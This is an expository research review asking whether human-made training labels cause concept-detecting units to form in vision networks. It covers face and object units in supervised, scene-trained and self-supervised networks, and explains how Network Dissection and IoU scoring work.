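# Do human-made labels cause concept detectors to form in neural networks?

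## The question and how it could be tested

A concept detector is a component of a neural network whose activity matches something people have a word for, such as an airplane, a face or a tree. Engineers rarely design these detectors. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained only to name kinds of places, such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway". They found a unit that responds to airplanes, although "airplane" was not one of the training labels. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) calls a concept emergent if the network learns it in training even though nobody built it in and it is not one of the labelled classes.

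The labels may have indirectly caused the airplane detector to form, since it is hard to tell an airfield from a car park without some response to airplanes. Or perhaps any network trained on enough photographs of airplanes would have formed one, even without labels.

### Units, targets and labels

A neural network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. An image enters as a grid of pixel values and passes through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. A unit is one of the values a layer computes, and its activation is that value for a given image. In a convolutional network, the type used in most of the vision studies, a unit is a filter that the network applies at every position of the image, so its activation is a map with a value for each position. The place-naming network has 13 convolutional layers, and the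 last has 512 units.

The network's weights start out random. Training adjusts them gradually to bring the network's output closer to a training target, which is the answer it should have given. In supervised training, the target is a label made by a person, such as "kitchen" for a photograph. In self-supervised training, a program computes the target from the data, for instance by removing the colour from a photograph and training the network to restore it. Contrastive training is a form of self-supervised training that rewards the network for representing two altered copies of one image similarly and different images differently. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* points out that this target does not presuppose that there are object categories.

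Calling a unit an airplane detector requires a measure. Bau and colleagues took the 1% of positions, across a large set of photographs, where a unit's activation was highest, and treated those as its active region. A separate program, a segmentation model, marked the positions that showed an airplane. The score is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (positions both active and airplane) ÷ (positions active, airplane or both)

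They named each unit after its best-scoring concept and did not count units that scored below 4%. This threshold is stricter than it looks. If airplanes fill 5% of all positions, a unit active only on airplanes can score at most 20%, because its active region covers just 1% of positions. A unit with no relation to airplanes would score about 0.8%.

### When a label names the concept, and when it does not

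ImageNet is a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object categories, including "airliner" and "warplane". A unit that detects airplanes is unsurprising in a network trained on ImageNet, because these labels name kinds of airplane.

The place-naming network is a harder case because its labels name places, which depend on the concept, rather than the concept itself. The label "airfield" gives the network information about airplanes even though nobody wrote "airplane", so the missing label does not show that labels were irrelevant. Bau and colleagues asked whether a scheme of several hundred scene classes might itself carry the distinctions needed to learn about objects, and they examined networks trained without labels to find out.

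Only training without any labels rules out this indirect route, and even then some cases are borderline. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* compares vision networks trained to predict a language model's numerical summary of a scene caption with networks trained to predict category labels. Nobody sorted the images into classes for the caption-trained networks, but captions describe what is in the picture, so it seems fairer to group them with labels than with self-supervision.

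The evidence is also lopsided. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that most techniques for investigating representations have focused on supervised networks. It also conjectures that networks that generate images should hold richer sets of concepts than networks that classify them.

### Four explanations

According to the label explanation, detectors form because people divided the training data into labelled categories. *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors* (2016) states the simplest version, that supervised training ties examples to semantic labels, so the last layer comes to represent the labelled concepts. The explanation can cover the airplane unit only if it also includes concepts that the labels imply but don't name.

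According to the task explanation, a unit forms because the network needs it to predict its target well, regardless of where the target came from. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, came to this view partly because a network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no units that detected colours, since its input contained none.

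The third candidate is regularity in the images. Wings appear with fuselages and tails in many photographs, so a training method that captures the structure of images efficiently might pick out that combination whatever the training target. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that networks with very different designs, tasks and training data represent natural images along a shared set of dimensions. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, found something similar in 162 models, and think it plausible that the shared dimensions reflect the visual world itself.

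Finally, the architecture alone might be enough to produce concept detectors. A convolutional network with random weights is already a set of image filters, and some of them may happen to respond more to one category than to others. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* cites reports of units selective for faces, and for the number of items in a picture, in untrained networks.

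In their pure forms the four make different predictions about which detectors a network will contain:

| Explanation | Trained on other labels | Trained on no labels | Not trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Different detectors, following the new labels | Few or none | None |
| Demands of the task | Different detectors, if the new labels call for other concepts | Those that the computed target requires | None |
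| Regularities in the images | Much the same detectors | Much the same detectors | None |
| Architecture with random weights | Much the same detectors | Much the same detectors | Already present |

Swapping one set of labels for another cannot show whether labels or task demands cause detectors to form, because both explanations predict nearly the same result. Training without labels can distinguish the two, but only if the substitute task requires the concept. If colouring a photograph requires recognizing textures but not airplanes, the task explanation also predicts that a colouring network will have no airplane unit, so the missing unit would not be evidence that labels cause such units to form. Researchers could separate task demands from image regularities by training networks on the same images with several computed targets and checking whether the detectors change.

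Nothing forces a single answer for every detector, either. Faces might need only the architecture while airplanes need a suitable task.

### What "cause" means here

In this report, human-made labels cause a detector if changing only the labels, while keeping the images, the architecture and the measure fixed, would change the detector. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* recommends the same approach for a different problem, varying the architecture, the objective or the training data separately to learn which of them is necessary and which is sufficient.

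Huang, Zhen and Liu (2021), in *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition*, came close to the required experiment. They trained AlexNet, an eight-layer network, to sort 1.1 million ImageNet photographs into 2 broad categories (living things and artifacts), then trained it again on the same photographs with 19 categories, such as bird, canine and furnishing. For each layer, they measured how similar the network's responses were to every pair of object categories, and compared the resulting pattern with that of an AlexNet trained on 1,000 categories. The patterns correlated above 0.89 through the first four layers, then diverged. At the last layer of the original design, the correlation was 0.89 for the 19-category network but only 0.65 for the 2-category one. The choice of labels therefore had little effect on the early layers but changed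 the late ones, where most detectors for whole objects are found.

However, these correlations measure similarity between category averages, not the number of detectors, so an airplane unit could appear or disappear without changing them much. Also, only the two coarse networks are strictly matched on images. They used photographs from only 866 of the 1,000 categories, while the comparison network had 1,000 outputs and so presumably trained on the full set.

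Other work also suggests that labels affect representations in general. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (2018) reports that training with everyday labels such as "dog", alone or alongside narrower ones such as "Dalmatian", gives representations that better capture the hierarchy of object categories. *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors* has a sharper design for studying detectors, supplying labels only at the coarsest level and then testing whether the finer concepts form anyway.

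All of these swap one set of labels for another. Removing labels altogether would also change the task, because a network must be trained on some target. One possible control is to keep the labels but assign them at random, which preserves the form of the task and removes the human judgement. Convolutional networks can fit random labels, as Zhou and colleagues mention in reviewing earlier work. But memorising arbitrary answers is so different from recognising places that an absence of detectors would be hard to interpret.

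Researchers can vary the task while holding everything else fixed. Of the 162 models Mahner and colleagues studied, 25 shared one architecture and one set of training images, but each was trained on a different visual task. They scored how consistently each network's dimensions recur in other models, and the type of task accounted for an estimated 60% of the variation in scores between the networks they could group. Object classification scored highest and removing noise from images scored lowest. Across all 162 models, they concluded that no single design choice explains which dimensions recur. This is compatible with the task mattering a good deal once the images and architecture are fixed, although recurring dimensions are not single units.

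The criterion also distinguishes the claim that labels are necessary for airplane units from the claim that they produced a particular one. If a network trained without labels forms an airplane unit, labels are not necessary for such units, but they may still have produced the one in the place-naming network. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses a case study of visual reasoning to illustrate this difference between necessary and sufficient mechanisms. It found that feedback connections, which earlier work had suggested were needed, might not be.

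### What usually differs besides the labels

Most published comparisons were not designed to meet this criterion, and the most common problem is that the training images differ as well as the labels. Zhou and colleagues found more kinds of detector in networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, than in networks trained on ImageNet. But the two datasets have different labels and different images, and Places images contain more objects, so the comparison doesn't show whether the labels or the images caused the difference.

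Architecture also affects how many concept detectors form. With labels and images held constant, the same study ranked five designs by how many distinct concepts their units matched, with ResNet first and AlexNet last. Batch normalization, a routine rescaling of activations during training, noticeably reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, while accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.5%. Tripling the last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768 produced many more detectors at about the same accuracy. Restarting the training from different random weights made little difference. A difference in architecture, batch normalization or layer width could therefore create a gap between a network trained with labels and one trained without them, even if the labels had no effect.

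Differences in the strength of training methods can also confound a comparison. In 2014, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* compared computer models with the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. A deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled images matched the human data better (a rank correlation of 0.24) than the best of the models without such training (0.17). The other models were mostly untrained or trained without supervision, though a few had learned from 884 labelled images. Because the deep network also used a stronger training method, the result provides little evidence about the effect of labels themselves. The same concern applies to every early comparison in which self-supervised networks did badly.

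Finally, the test should use the same list of concepts for every network. Even a fixed list can favour some networks over others, so the people who choose the concepts can still influence the result.

### How people shape a network without labelling its examples

Even when a network is trained without labels, people choose its pictures. The image generator that Bau and colleagues studied received no annotations, but it learned from 2.21 million photographs of kitchens, drawn from a collection that people had helped to sort, so somebody had already decided what counts as a kitchen. Photographers also choose how to frame their subjects. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* raises the possibility that ImageNet's close, centred views are critical for learning features of objects, and describes training self-supervised networks on several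 other image sets to test this. The mix of subjects in a dataset also reflects human choices. For example, about a tenth of ImageNet's labels are breeds of dog.

*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* uses "diet" to mean the range of content in the training images, and treats the features a contrastive network learns as intrinsically dependent on that diet. A network trained only on faces will develop features for telling faces apart. The causal criterion holds the images fixed, so it cannot detect this kind of influence. An experiment could show that labels are unnecessary without showing whether images from a camera pointed at random would have worked as well as images people chose to take.

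People also supply the words used to describe units. Zhou and colleagues scored units against 1,197 concepts, nearly all taken from existing labelled datasets and merged so that each corresponds to an English word. They warn that a unit will score badly if it matches an understandable concept that isn't on the list. Bau and colleagues used 1,825 concepts and replaced hand-marked test images with a segmentation model. Their method still depends on human labels because, as *Concept-Monitor* (2023) observes, segmentation models need dense concept labels for their own training.

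Räz argues that a longer list of concepts would not fully solve the problem. He applies the "bad lot" objection from the philosophy of science, according to which the best explanation in a limited set may still be false because the set may not include the true one. People can avoid a fixed list by inspecting the active regions and naming them freely, but the same region of an image fits many descriptions. Where a person sees a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz recommends looking for the same concept with several methods that fail in different ways.

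For the question about labels, the main risk is that a fixed vocabulary hides concepts it has no words for. Self-supervised training might produce units that detect real and useful regularities with no English name. Those units would not be counted, so the network would appear to lack concepts when it only lacked the ones on the list. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (2020) reverses the procedure, starting from groupings that the machine discovered and testing whether people can learn them. This removes the fixed list, but people still decide what counts as a concept.

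## Detectors for unlabelled concepts, 2012 to 2015

### A face unit from unlabelled video

Around 2011, networks trained on unlabelled images had mostly learned simple features such as edges and blobs. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a much larger network could learn to detect faces. An earlier network had done so, but all its training images were aligned photographs of faces, so people had in effect sorted them beforehand. To avoid this, Le and colleagues took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Faces filled only a small part of these frames; off-the-shelf software detected a face in fewer than 3% of 100,000 random patches.

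Their network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through intermediate units. It repeated one stage three times. Each stage filtered small patches of its input, pooled the outputs of neighbouring filters into a single value, and evened out local contrast, which gave nine layers in all. Training minimised this quantity for each stage, summed over the images:

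(squared error in reproducing the stage's input) + 0.1 × (sum of the pooled values)

The first term keeps the units from discarding information. The second penalizes many pooled values being high at once, which tends to group filters that respond to similar things into the same pool. Neither term refers to faces or any other category. Unlike in a convolutional network, filters at different positions had separate weights, so each unit covered one part of the image. The network had a billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines.

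Le and colleagues looked for a face detector among the network's units by showing it 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were photographs of faces from a public collection and the rest were random pictures from ImageNet. For each unit, they classified an image as a face if the unit's activation passed a threshold, tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds, and kept the most accurate. They reported the accuracy of the best unit in the network. They did the same for cat faces and human bodies, using test sets with the same share of positive images, so labelling every image negative would be 64.8% accurate on all three.

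Le and colleagues compared the winning units with several simpler alternatives (accuracy in %):

| | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best unit, same network with random weights | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best unit in the first layer after training | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best of 100,000 training patches used as templates | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
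| Best unit after training | 81.7 | 76.8 | 74.6 |

They then removed every training frame in which the face finder detected a face, and trained the network again. The best unit's accuracy on faces fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below the best template. The architecture and training target stayed the same and only the content of the images changed, so the drop suggests that the unit formed because the frames contained faces. The low score with random weights also suggests that the architecture alone did not produce the unit.

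### What choosing the best unit does to the claim

Choosing a unit and its threshold on the same images used to score it always raises its score a little. The effect should be small here, because with 37,000 test images, even the luckiest of a million units unrelated to faces could gain only a percentage point or so by chance. The random-weights network was also scored by its best unit, and that unit reached only 67.0%.

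The bigger problem is that Le and colleagues needed thousands of photographs already sorted into faces and other things to find the unit, since nothing in the network marks it out. They showed that training without labels produced at least one unit whose activity goes with faces, but not that the network had many such units or that faces were an important category in its representation. The unit was also only a rough detector of faces. It got about 6,800 of the 37,000 images wrong, roughly half as many as always answering "no" would.

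Another weakness of the face test is that the faces came from one collection and the other images from a different one, so a unit could score well by responding to anything else that distinguishes the two, such as framing. Le and colleagues partly checked for this. They computed the input that would excite the unit most, and it looked like a face. They also enlarged, shifted and rotated a few faces and found that the unit kept responding. The human-body test is more reassuring because its positive and negative images came from the same benchmark, and training still raised the best unit's score from 66.5% to 76.8%.

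They also ran a test that doesn't depend on choosing a unit. They trained the network to recognise about 22,000 ImageNet categories, starting either from random weights or from weights it had learned without labels from YouTube and ImageNet images. Starting from the learned weights raised accuracy from 13.6% to 15.8%. So the network had learned something useful about objects in general without labels, though the 2.2-point gain is weak evidence about whether individual units matched concepts.

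Le and colleagues cautiously concluded that a baby could in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them. Their evidence supports this qualified claim. It suggests that weak detectors for faces, cats and bodies can form without labels, but it doesn't show whether labels would have produced better detectors or more of them.

### Faces and text in networks trained on object labels

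By then, researchers usually studied networks trained on labelled data. AlexNet had won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and researchers wanted to know what its intermediate layers did. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a similar eight-layer network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. To see what a unit responded to, they kept one of its activations, set the others in the layer to zero, and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse down to the pixels. This produced a picture of the pattern that caused the activation. They made these pictures for the nine strongest activations of each randomly selected unit.

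Units in deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Second-layer units responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour. The third layer had a unit for mesh patterns and another for text, which has no label in ImageNet. The fourth layer had units for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had units for keyboards and for whole dogs, which have many ImageNet labels. Another fifth-layer unit responded to the grass behind the objects, although the nine photographs that activated it most had little else in common.

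Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across three photographs. At each position, they recorded the probability the network gave to the correct label and the activity of the fifth-layer unit that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. For a Pomeranian, both depended on the dog's face. For a car, the strongest unit responded to writing on the bodywork, but the probability depended most on the wheel. In a photograph of people with a dog, the strongest unit responded to the human faces, but covering the dog lowered the probability most.

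The three photographs show that a unit can respond strongly to a concept in an image without that concept determining the network's output. This complicates the task explanation, although three photographs are little evidence.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, built software that displays every unit of an AlexNet-style network while a user moves objects in front of a webcam. Unit 151 in the fifth layer responded to the faces of people, lions and a cat, across changes in size, pose, lighting and background. Other units in the fourth and fifth layers responded to text, flowers and fruit. The network's 1,000 labels included neither faces nor text. They argued that the network learns to identify faces and text because these are "useful partial information" for choosing a label later.

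Yosinski and colleagues did not test this, and their evidence for the detectors was visual inspection, with no threshold or error rate. Their examples show how easily inspection can mislead. The nine images that most strongly activated unit 151 were all human faces, so someone who looked only at those would have called it a human-face unit and missed its response to cats and lions. Another unit responded most strongly to dog faces but also to flowers printed on a blanket. They also noted that some units matched no natural part of an object, and that the network may divide up the world differently from people.

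### Why a missing face label does not mean missing faces

A network trained to name objects also learns about faces because many photographs of objects include people. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) marked every face in the 1,000-category collection with face-detection software, then had paid workers correct the results. Only three categories are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but 243,198 of the 1.43 million images, or 17%, contain at least one face. In 106 categories, more than half the images do.

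The faces are also spread very unevenly. They appear in 58.9% of images of clothing and 47.6% of images of musical instruments, but only 1.7% of images of birds. If a network detects a face, the odds that the image is labelled as clothing rather than a bird rise about 35-fold. ImageNet's labels therefore carry information about faces, much as "airfield" carries information about airplanes. A face unit in such a network is consistent with the broad form of the label explanation, but also with the task and image explanations.

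Faces seem to be of little use for choosing most labels, since hiding them barely lowers accuracy. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested 15 networks with all faces blurred, average accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.4%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.0% to 55.8%. The losses were larger for objects that sit on the face. The chance that the right label was among a network's top five guesses fell by 8.7 percentage points for masks and 8.9 for harmonicas.

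This difference of a fraction of a point is not decisive evidence against the usefulness explanation, although it seems too small to explain why a whole unit would detect faces. The networks were trained on blurred images as well, so they could have learned to rely on shoulders, clothing or the blur itself, which marks where a face was. A feature can be useful even if a network can easily replace it when it is missing.

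Yang and colleagues trained networks on normal or blurred images, then trained them further to recognise attributes of celebrities' faces, such as smiling. They did not examine individual units, but the results are relevant to them. After blurred training, AlexNet's mean average precision was lower (50.7 against 55.5), but a 34-layer ResNet's was slightly higher (56.5 against 55.6). Yang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet training may teach only low-level features that are not specific to faces, and that the networks learn about faces in the later training. If that were true of every design, it would be hard to reconcile with the face unit Yosinski and colleagues found. AlexNet's drop is more consistent with the network having learned a face feature during ImageNet training.

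### Objects in a network trained on scenes

The face and text units were incidental finds. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied unlabelled concepts deliberately, by looking for object detectors in a network trained to label places. They compared this network, which learned 205 scene categories from 2.4 million photographs in the Places collection, with one that learned ImageNet's 1,000 object categories from half as many photographs. Both networks used the AlexNet architecture and started from random weights.

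They first tested which parts of a picture the scene network relied on. They divided a correctly classified photograph into regions and removed the one whose removal least reduced the correct category's score. They repeated this until the network misclassified the picture. The regions left just before that were roughly the minimum it needed. In one version of the experiment, a program drew the regions. In another, they used photographs in which people had already outlined the objects, so they could count how often each kind of object remained. A bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. Paintings remained in 81% of art galleries, a carousel in 75% of amusement parks, and bookcases in 96% of bookstores.

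This suggests that the network as a whole depends on objects, but not that any single unit detects them. To examine individual units, Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 pictures of objects and scenes through both networks and collected the images that activated each unit most strongly. They covered a small square of each image at about 5,000 positions, one at a time, to see where this changed the unit's activation. In the fifth and last convolutional layer of the scene network, the region that affected a unit's activation was on average 72 pixels across, although its connections would allow 195. They could then crop each image to the part the unit responded to.

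Crowd workers saw the top 60 images for a unit, cut down in this way. They described what the images had in common, marked those that did not fit, and assigned the shared idea to one of six types, from simple elements and colours up to objects and scenes. Before they could submit, workers also had to reject three added images with strongly negative activations. A unit's precision is the share of the 60 images that fit its description. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) gives the cut-off for an object detector as a precision above 75%.

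The scene network had many more object detectors than the object network. In the slides for a later talk, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhou reports 151 object detectors among the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional layer, and 59 among the object network's 256. The paper says that 115 of the scene network's units do not detect objects, which leaves 141. It is unclear why the two counts differ, but with either count, more than half of the scene network's units count as object detectors, compared with 23% of the object network's.

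The two networks also detected different kinds of object. The scene network had six units for lamps, each responding most strongly to a different sort of lamp, and nine for people at different sizes or doing different things. The object network had 23 units for dogs or parts of dogs, which reflects the large number of dog labels in ImageNet.

High precision can make a unit look like a better detector than it is, though. Suppose 10,000 of the 200,000 pictures contain a lamp, and 50 of a unit's top 60 do. The unit's precision is 83%, but those 50 are only 0.5% of the pictures with lamps. Precision shows that a lamp is usually present when the unit activates very strongly, but not whether lamps usually cause strong activation.

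Gale and colleagues examined units in AlexNet using 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. They found that even the most selective units missed many images in their category, responded to many images outside it, or both. They got similar results for units that others had called object detectors in two later architectures, trained on objects or scenes. They concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

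That conclusion is too strong for unlabelled concepts. Their AlexNet analysis scored units against the 1,000 training categories, and even a perfect face detector would fail that test because faces appear in hundreds of categories. But the criticism gives reason to doubt that "detector" is the right word for the 2014 result. It is safer to say that many units in the scene network respond most strongly to particular kinds of object. The criticism casts less doubt on the gap between the two networks, since workers judged both by the same measure.

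### Frequent objects or informative ones

A scene network might have lamp units because lamps are common in photographs of rooms, or because lamps help distinguish one kind of room from another. Zhou and colleagues compared these explanations using 8,220 photographs from the same 205 scene categories, in which people had outlined all the objects. They found a correlation of 0.54 between how often each kind of object appeared and how many units detected it.

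Next they measured how well each kind of object predicted the scene category, and counted the categories for which that object was the best predictor. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units that detected the object. They concluded that, to a large extent, the network detects the objects that best discriminate between scenes.

This is the most direct evidence from these years about why detectors form. Walls and floors are everywhere in indoor photographs but do little to distinguish one room from another. If common patterns in the images were enough, the network should have developed many units for them. Which objects are informative, however, depends on the labels. If the same photographs were sorted by country or by time of day, different objects would be informative, and the label and task explanations both predict that different units would form.

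Still, these are two correlations in one network. Common objects have more chances to be informative, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how well informativeness predicts the number of units once frequency is held fixed. Frequency is also a crude stand-in for the structure of images. A training method might more readily form detectors for objects with a distinctive and consistent appearance, and such objects could also be good clues to a scene. Changing the labels on the same photographs would test whether the labels were responsible, but Zhou and colleagues did not do this.

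### The argument from scenes to objects

Even before they looked, Zhou and colleagues had a reason to expect object detectors in a network trained on scenes. They argued that it is hard to predict which parts a network will learn to detect when it is trained on faces. People name the eyes, nose and mouth, but these keep nearly the same arrangement in every face, so a network could divide a face quite differently and recognise it just as well. By contrast, the bed, lamp and side table in a bedroom can be arranged in many ways, so a network can't rely on one large fixed pattern and does better to recognise each object separately. Many scene categories also share objects, so a single unit that detects lamps can help identify several categories.

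They accepted that a network could instead classify scenes by texture or overall layout. The experiments tested which of these it used, and the results favour objects, with some reservations. In the version with hand-drawn outlines, only regions that people had outlined and named could survive. Removing a large region, such as a bed, is also likely to change a score more than removing a small one. The units that do not detect objects suggest that the network uses other information as well. The paper suggests that these units reflect incomplete learning, or a representation of textures and parts that works alongside the objects.

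The comparison between the two networks doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the images also changed and the scene network was trained on twice as many. Some of the gap may also come from the way people describe units. ImageNet's close-ups encourage units that detect parts of objects, and in the talk slides a unit that responds to legs is classified under a separate type, "object part".

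Zhou and colleagues also compared their result with the face unit that Le and colleagues found in a network trained without labels, writing that many more objects emerge under scene supervision. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because Zhou's crowd workers could write down anything they saw, while Le and colleagues tested for only three concepts. They could not have found more than three kinds of detector, however many their network contained.

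The scene network shows that units can become selective for a concept that no label names. But its labels are human-made, and they carry information about objects because people tend to sort rooms by what is in them.

The argument from scenes to objects applies to any training target that requires a network to tell scenes apart, whether a person or a program supplies the target. If the argument is right, a task without labels should also produce object units when it is demanding enough, but not when it is easy. Zhou and colleagues left other tasks for future work. Paying crowd workers to name units for dozens of networks would have been too expensive, so later studies scored units automatically.

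## Counting detectors across training tasks, 2016 to 2020

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored 24 networks, using a labelled image set and a formula in place of the crowd workers from the 2014 scene study. Ten of the networks had learned without human-made labels, so the study could compare training tasks as well as architectures.

### How Network Dissection scores a unit

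The 1,197 concepts mentioned earlier come from this image set, called Broden, which merges five existing collections. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of workshop slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, gives its size as 63,305 pictures. Annotators outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. Texture and scene labels apply to a whole picture, and a program gave every pixel one of 11 colour names.

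The 2020 study of the place-naming network scored units in much the same way, but with a threshold of 1% instead of 0.5%. The steps are:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in the set.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture. The pixels above the threshold are the unit's active region.
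4. For each concept, compute the IoU (shared pixels divided by pixels in either region) over the whole set rather than picture by picture.
5. Name the unit after its best-scoring concept, and count it as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose the set has 1,000,000 pixels. A unit is active on 5,000 of them, cars cover 8,000, and the two regions share 1,500. Together the regions cover 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,500 = 11,500 pixels, so the IoU is 1,500/11,500, or 0.13.

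That score is more than three times the cut-off, yet only 30% of the active region shows a car, and the region covers only 19% of the car pixels. At the cut-off of 0.04, the active region and the car region would share 500 pixels, a tenth of the active region. A unit unrelated to cars would share about 40 pixels and score 0.003. So a score of 0.04 is far above chance, but it doesn't mean the unit reliably finds cars.

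The fixed threshold caps scores, as in the earlier airplane example, and for very common concepts the cap is below the 0.04 cut-off. If sky covers 200,000 of the 1,000,000 pixels, a unit active only on sky can't score more than 5,000/200,000, or 0.025, so it fails. If a concept covers a share *p* of the pixels, and *p* is more than 0.5%, the highest possible score is 0.005/*p*, which is below 0.04 when *p* is more than 12.5%.

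In practice the limit is looser. The formula skips pictures with no labels of the same type as the concept, so a unit's active region can fill more than 0.5% of the counted pixels, and sky units do pass in some networks. But units for common things are still less likely to pass, so a network with no unit that passes as a wall detector may still respond to walls.

The same rule may favor textures. Broden has 47 textures, averaging 140 pictures each, which together make up about a tenth of the dataset. A unit that responds mainly to those pictures could be active on up to 5% of the pixels that count for textures, while each texture covers about 2% of them. Such a unit needs a much weaker preference for one texture to reach 0.04 than it would for a typical object.

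The 0.5% threshold is also a choice. Zhou and colleagues tried others and found that looser ones match units to general concepts such as colours. For example, a unit sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses both became detectors of brown. The strict threshold captures only what activates a unit most strongly, not everything the unit responds to.

To check the automatic names, raters looked at the pictures that most strongly activated each unit of a scene-trained AlexNet. In the last convolutional layer, people had found an interpretation for 194 of the 256 units. Raters accepted the automatic name for 71% of those, and a name written by a person for 91%. For object units the figures were 75% and 90%, but for texture units they were 39% and 96%, so the method's texture names are much less trustworthy than its object names.

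### Counts for each training task

A network can have many detectors for only a few concepts. MIT CSAIL, where the method was developed, reports on its page for a very early stage of training that the fourth layer of a scene network had 166 detectors among 384 units. These detectors covered only 20 distinct concepts, and many of them detected grass. Bau and colleagues therefore compared networks by how many distinct concepts their units detected.

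AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene ranked first by this measure. The networks trained without labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Bau and colleagues write on the project's website that no self-supervised task came close to training on ImageNet or Places labels.

The laboratory also published the score of every unit in some of the networks. These are the counts for the last convolutional layer, which has 256 units:

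| Training target | Detectors | Distinct concepts | Object detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene labels | 99 | 61 | 51 |
| Sound accompanying a video frame | 48 | 21 | 7 |
| Camera movement ("learning by moving") | 60 | 16 | 9 |
| Camera movement ("ego-motion") | 37 | 13 | 2 |

MIT CSAIL lists 51 object detectors in the scene network, covering 31 kinds of object, including airplanes, beds, stoves and horses. It lists seven in the sound network, covering cars, trees, grass, sea and mountains. The two networks have almost the same number of texture detectors, 36 and 37, so nearly all of the difference in their detector counts comes from objects.

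The two camera-movement networks did worse. MIT CSAIL lists object detectors for sky, grass, sea and road in the "learning by moving" network, and two object detectors in the "ego-motion" network, both for sky.

Detector counts also vary a good deal among networks trained on labels. The slides by Zhou and colleagues list 81 object detectors of 40 kinds for an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories, and 49 of 21 kinds for one trained on ImageNet's object labels. A different scene network, the one in the table, has 51 detectors of 31 kinds, which puts it about midway between the other two in number of kinds. The evidence that scene labels produce more detectors than object labels is therefore weaker than the evidence that either produces more than the self-supervised tasks of the time.

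Bau and colleagues also tested an AlexNet with random weights, but they do not discuss how it scored.

The papers attribute the differences between networks to the demands of each task. The sound network may need to recognise people and cars because they make noises. The puzzle network, trained to put shuffled pieces of a picture back in order, has to learn how the parts of an object fit together, and some part and object detectors formed in it. Recognising textures may be enough to colour a grey photograph or track a moving patch.

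This fits the counts, but Bau and colleagues proposed it after seeing them. Their most quoted example is that the colouring network has almost no colour detectors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the same layer the scene network has only one and the sound network has none, although both were given colour pictures. The threshold helps to explain why there are so few. The 11 colour names share all the pixels, so an average colour covers 9% of them, and a perfect detector for it could score only about 0.055.

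### Head and person units

Networks trained on scene labels can help test whether face detectors form without labels for things that have faces. Many ImageNet labels name animals, which have faces, but scene labels such as "kitchen" and "coast" don't name anything with a face. If a scene network still has units dedicated to faces, the reason may be that faces help it recognise places, or just that they appear in the photographs.

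The scene network does have such units, but only a few. Unit 246 in its last convolutional layer matches heads with an IoU of 0.08, and unit 110 matches people with an IoU of 0.05. Bau and colleagues also show a head unit in another scene-trained AlexNet. Units 246 and 110 came to match their concepts more closely during training. At an early stage, MIT CSAIL recorded unit 246 just below the cut-off and unit 110 at 0.03.

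More head units form in the middle of the network, and they form earlier. MIT CSAIL lists four in the third layer of a scene-trained network, scoring between 0.04 and 0.06. Three of the four had already passed the cut-off in its list for an early stage of training. Third-layer units cover a smaller part of the picture and usually respond to simpler patterns, so they may be picking up skin tones or rounded outlines more than faces.

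Networks trained without labels have head units too:

| Training target | Best head unit (IoU) | Other units for people above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scene labels | 0.08 | One for people (0.05) |
| Sound | 0.06 | A second for heads (0.05), one for hair (0.04) |
| Colouring grey photographs | 0.038 | None reported |

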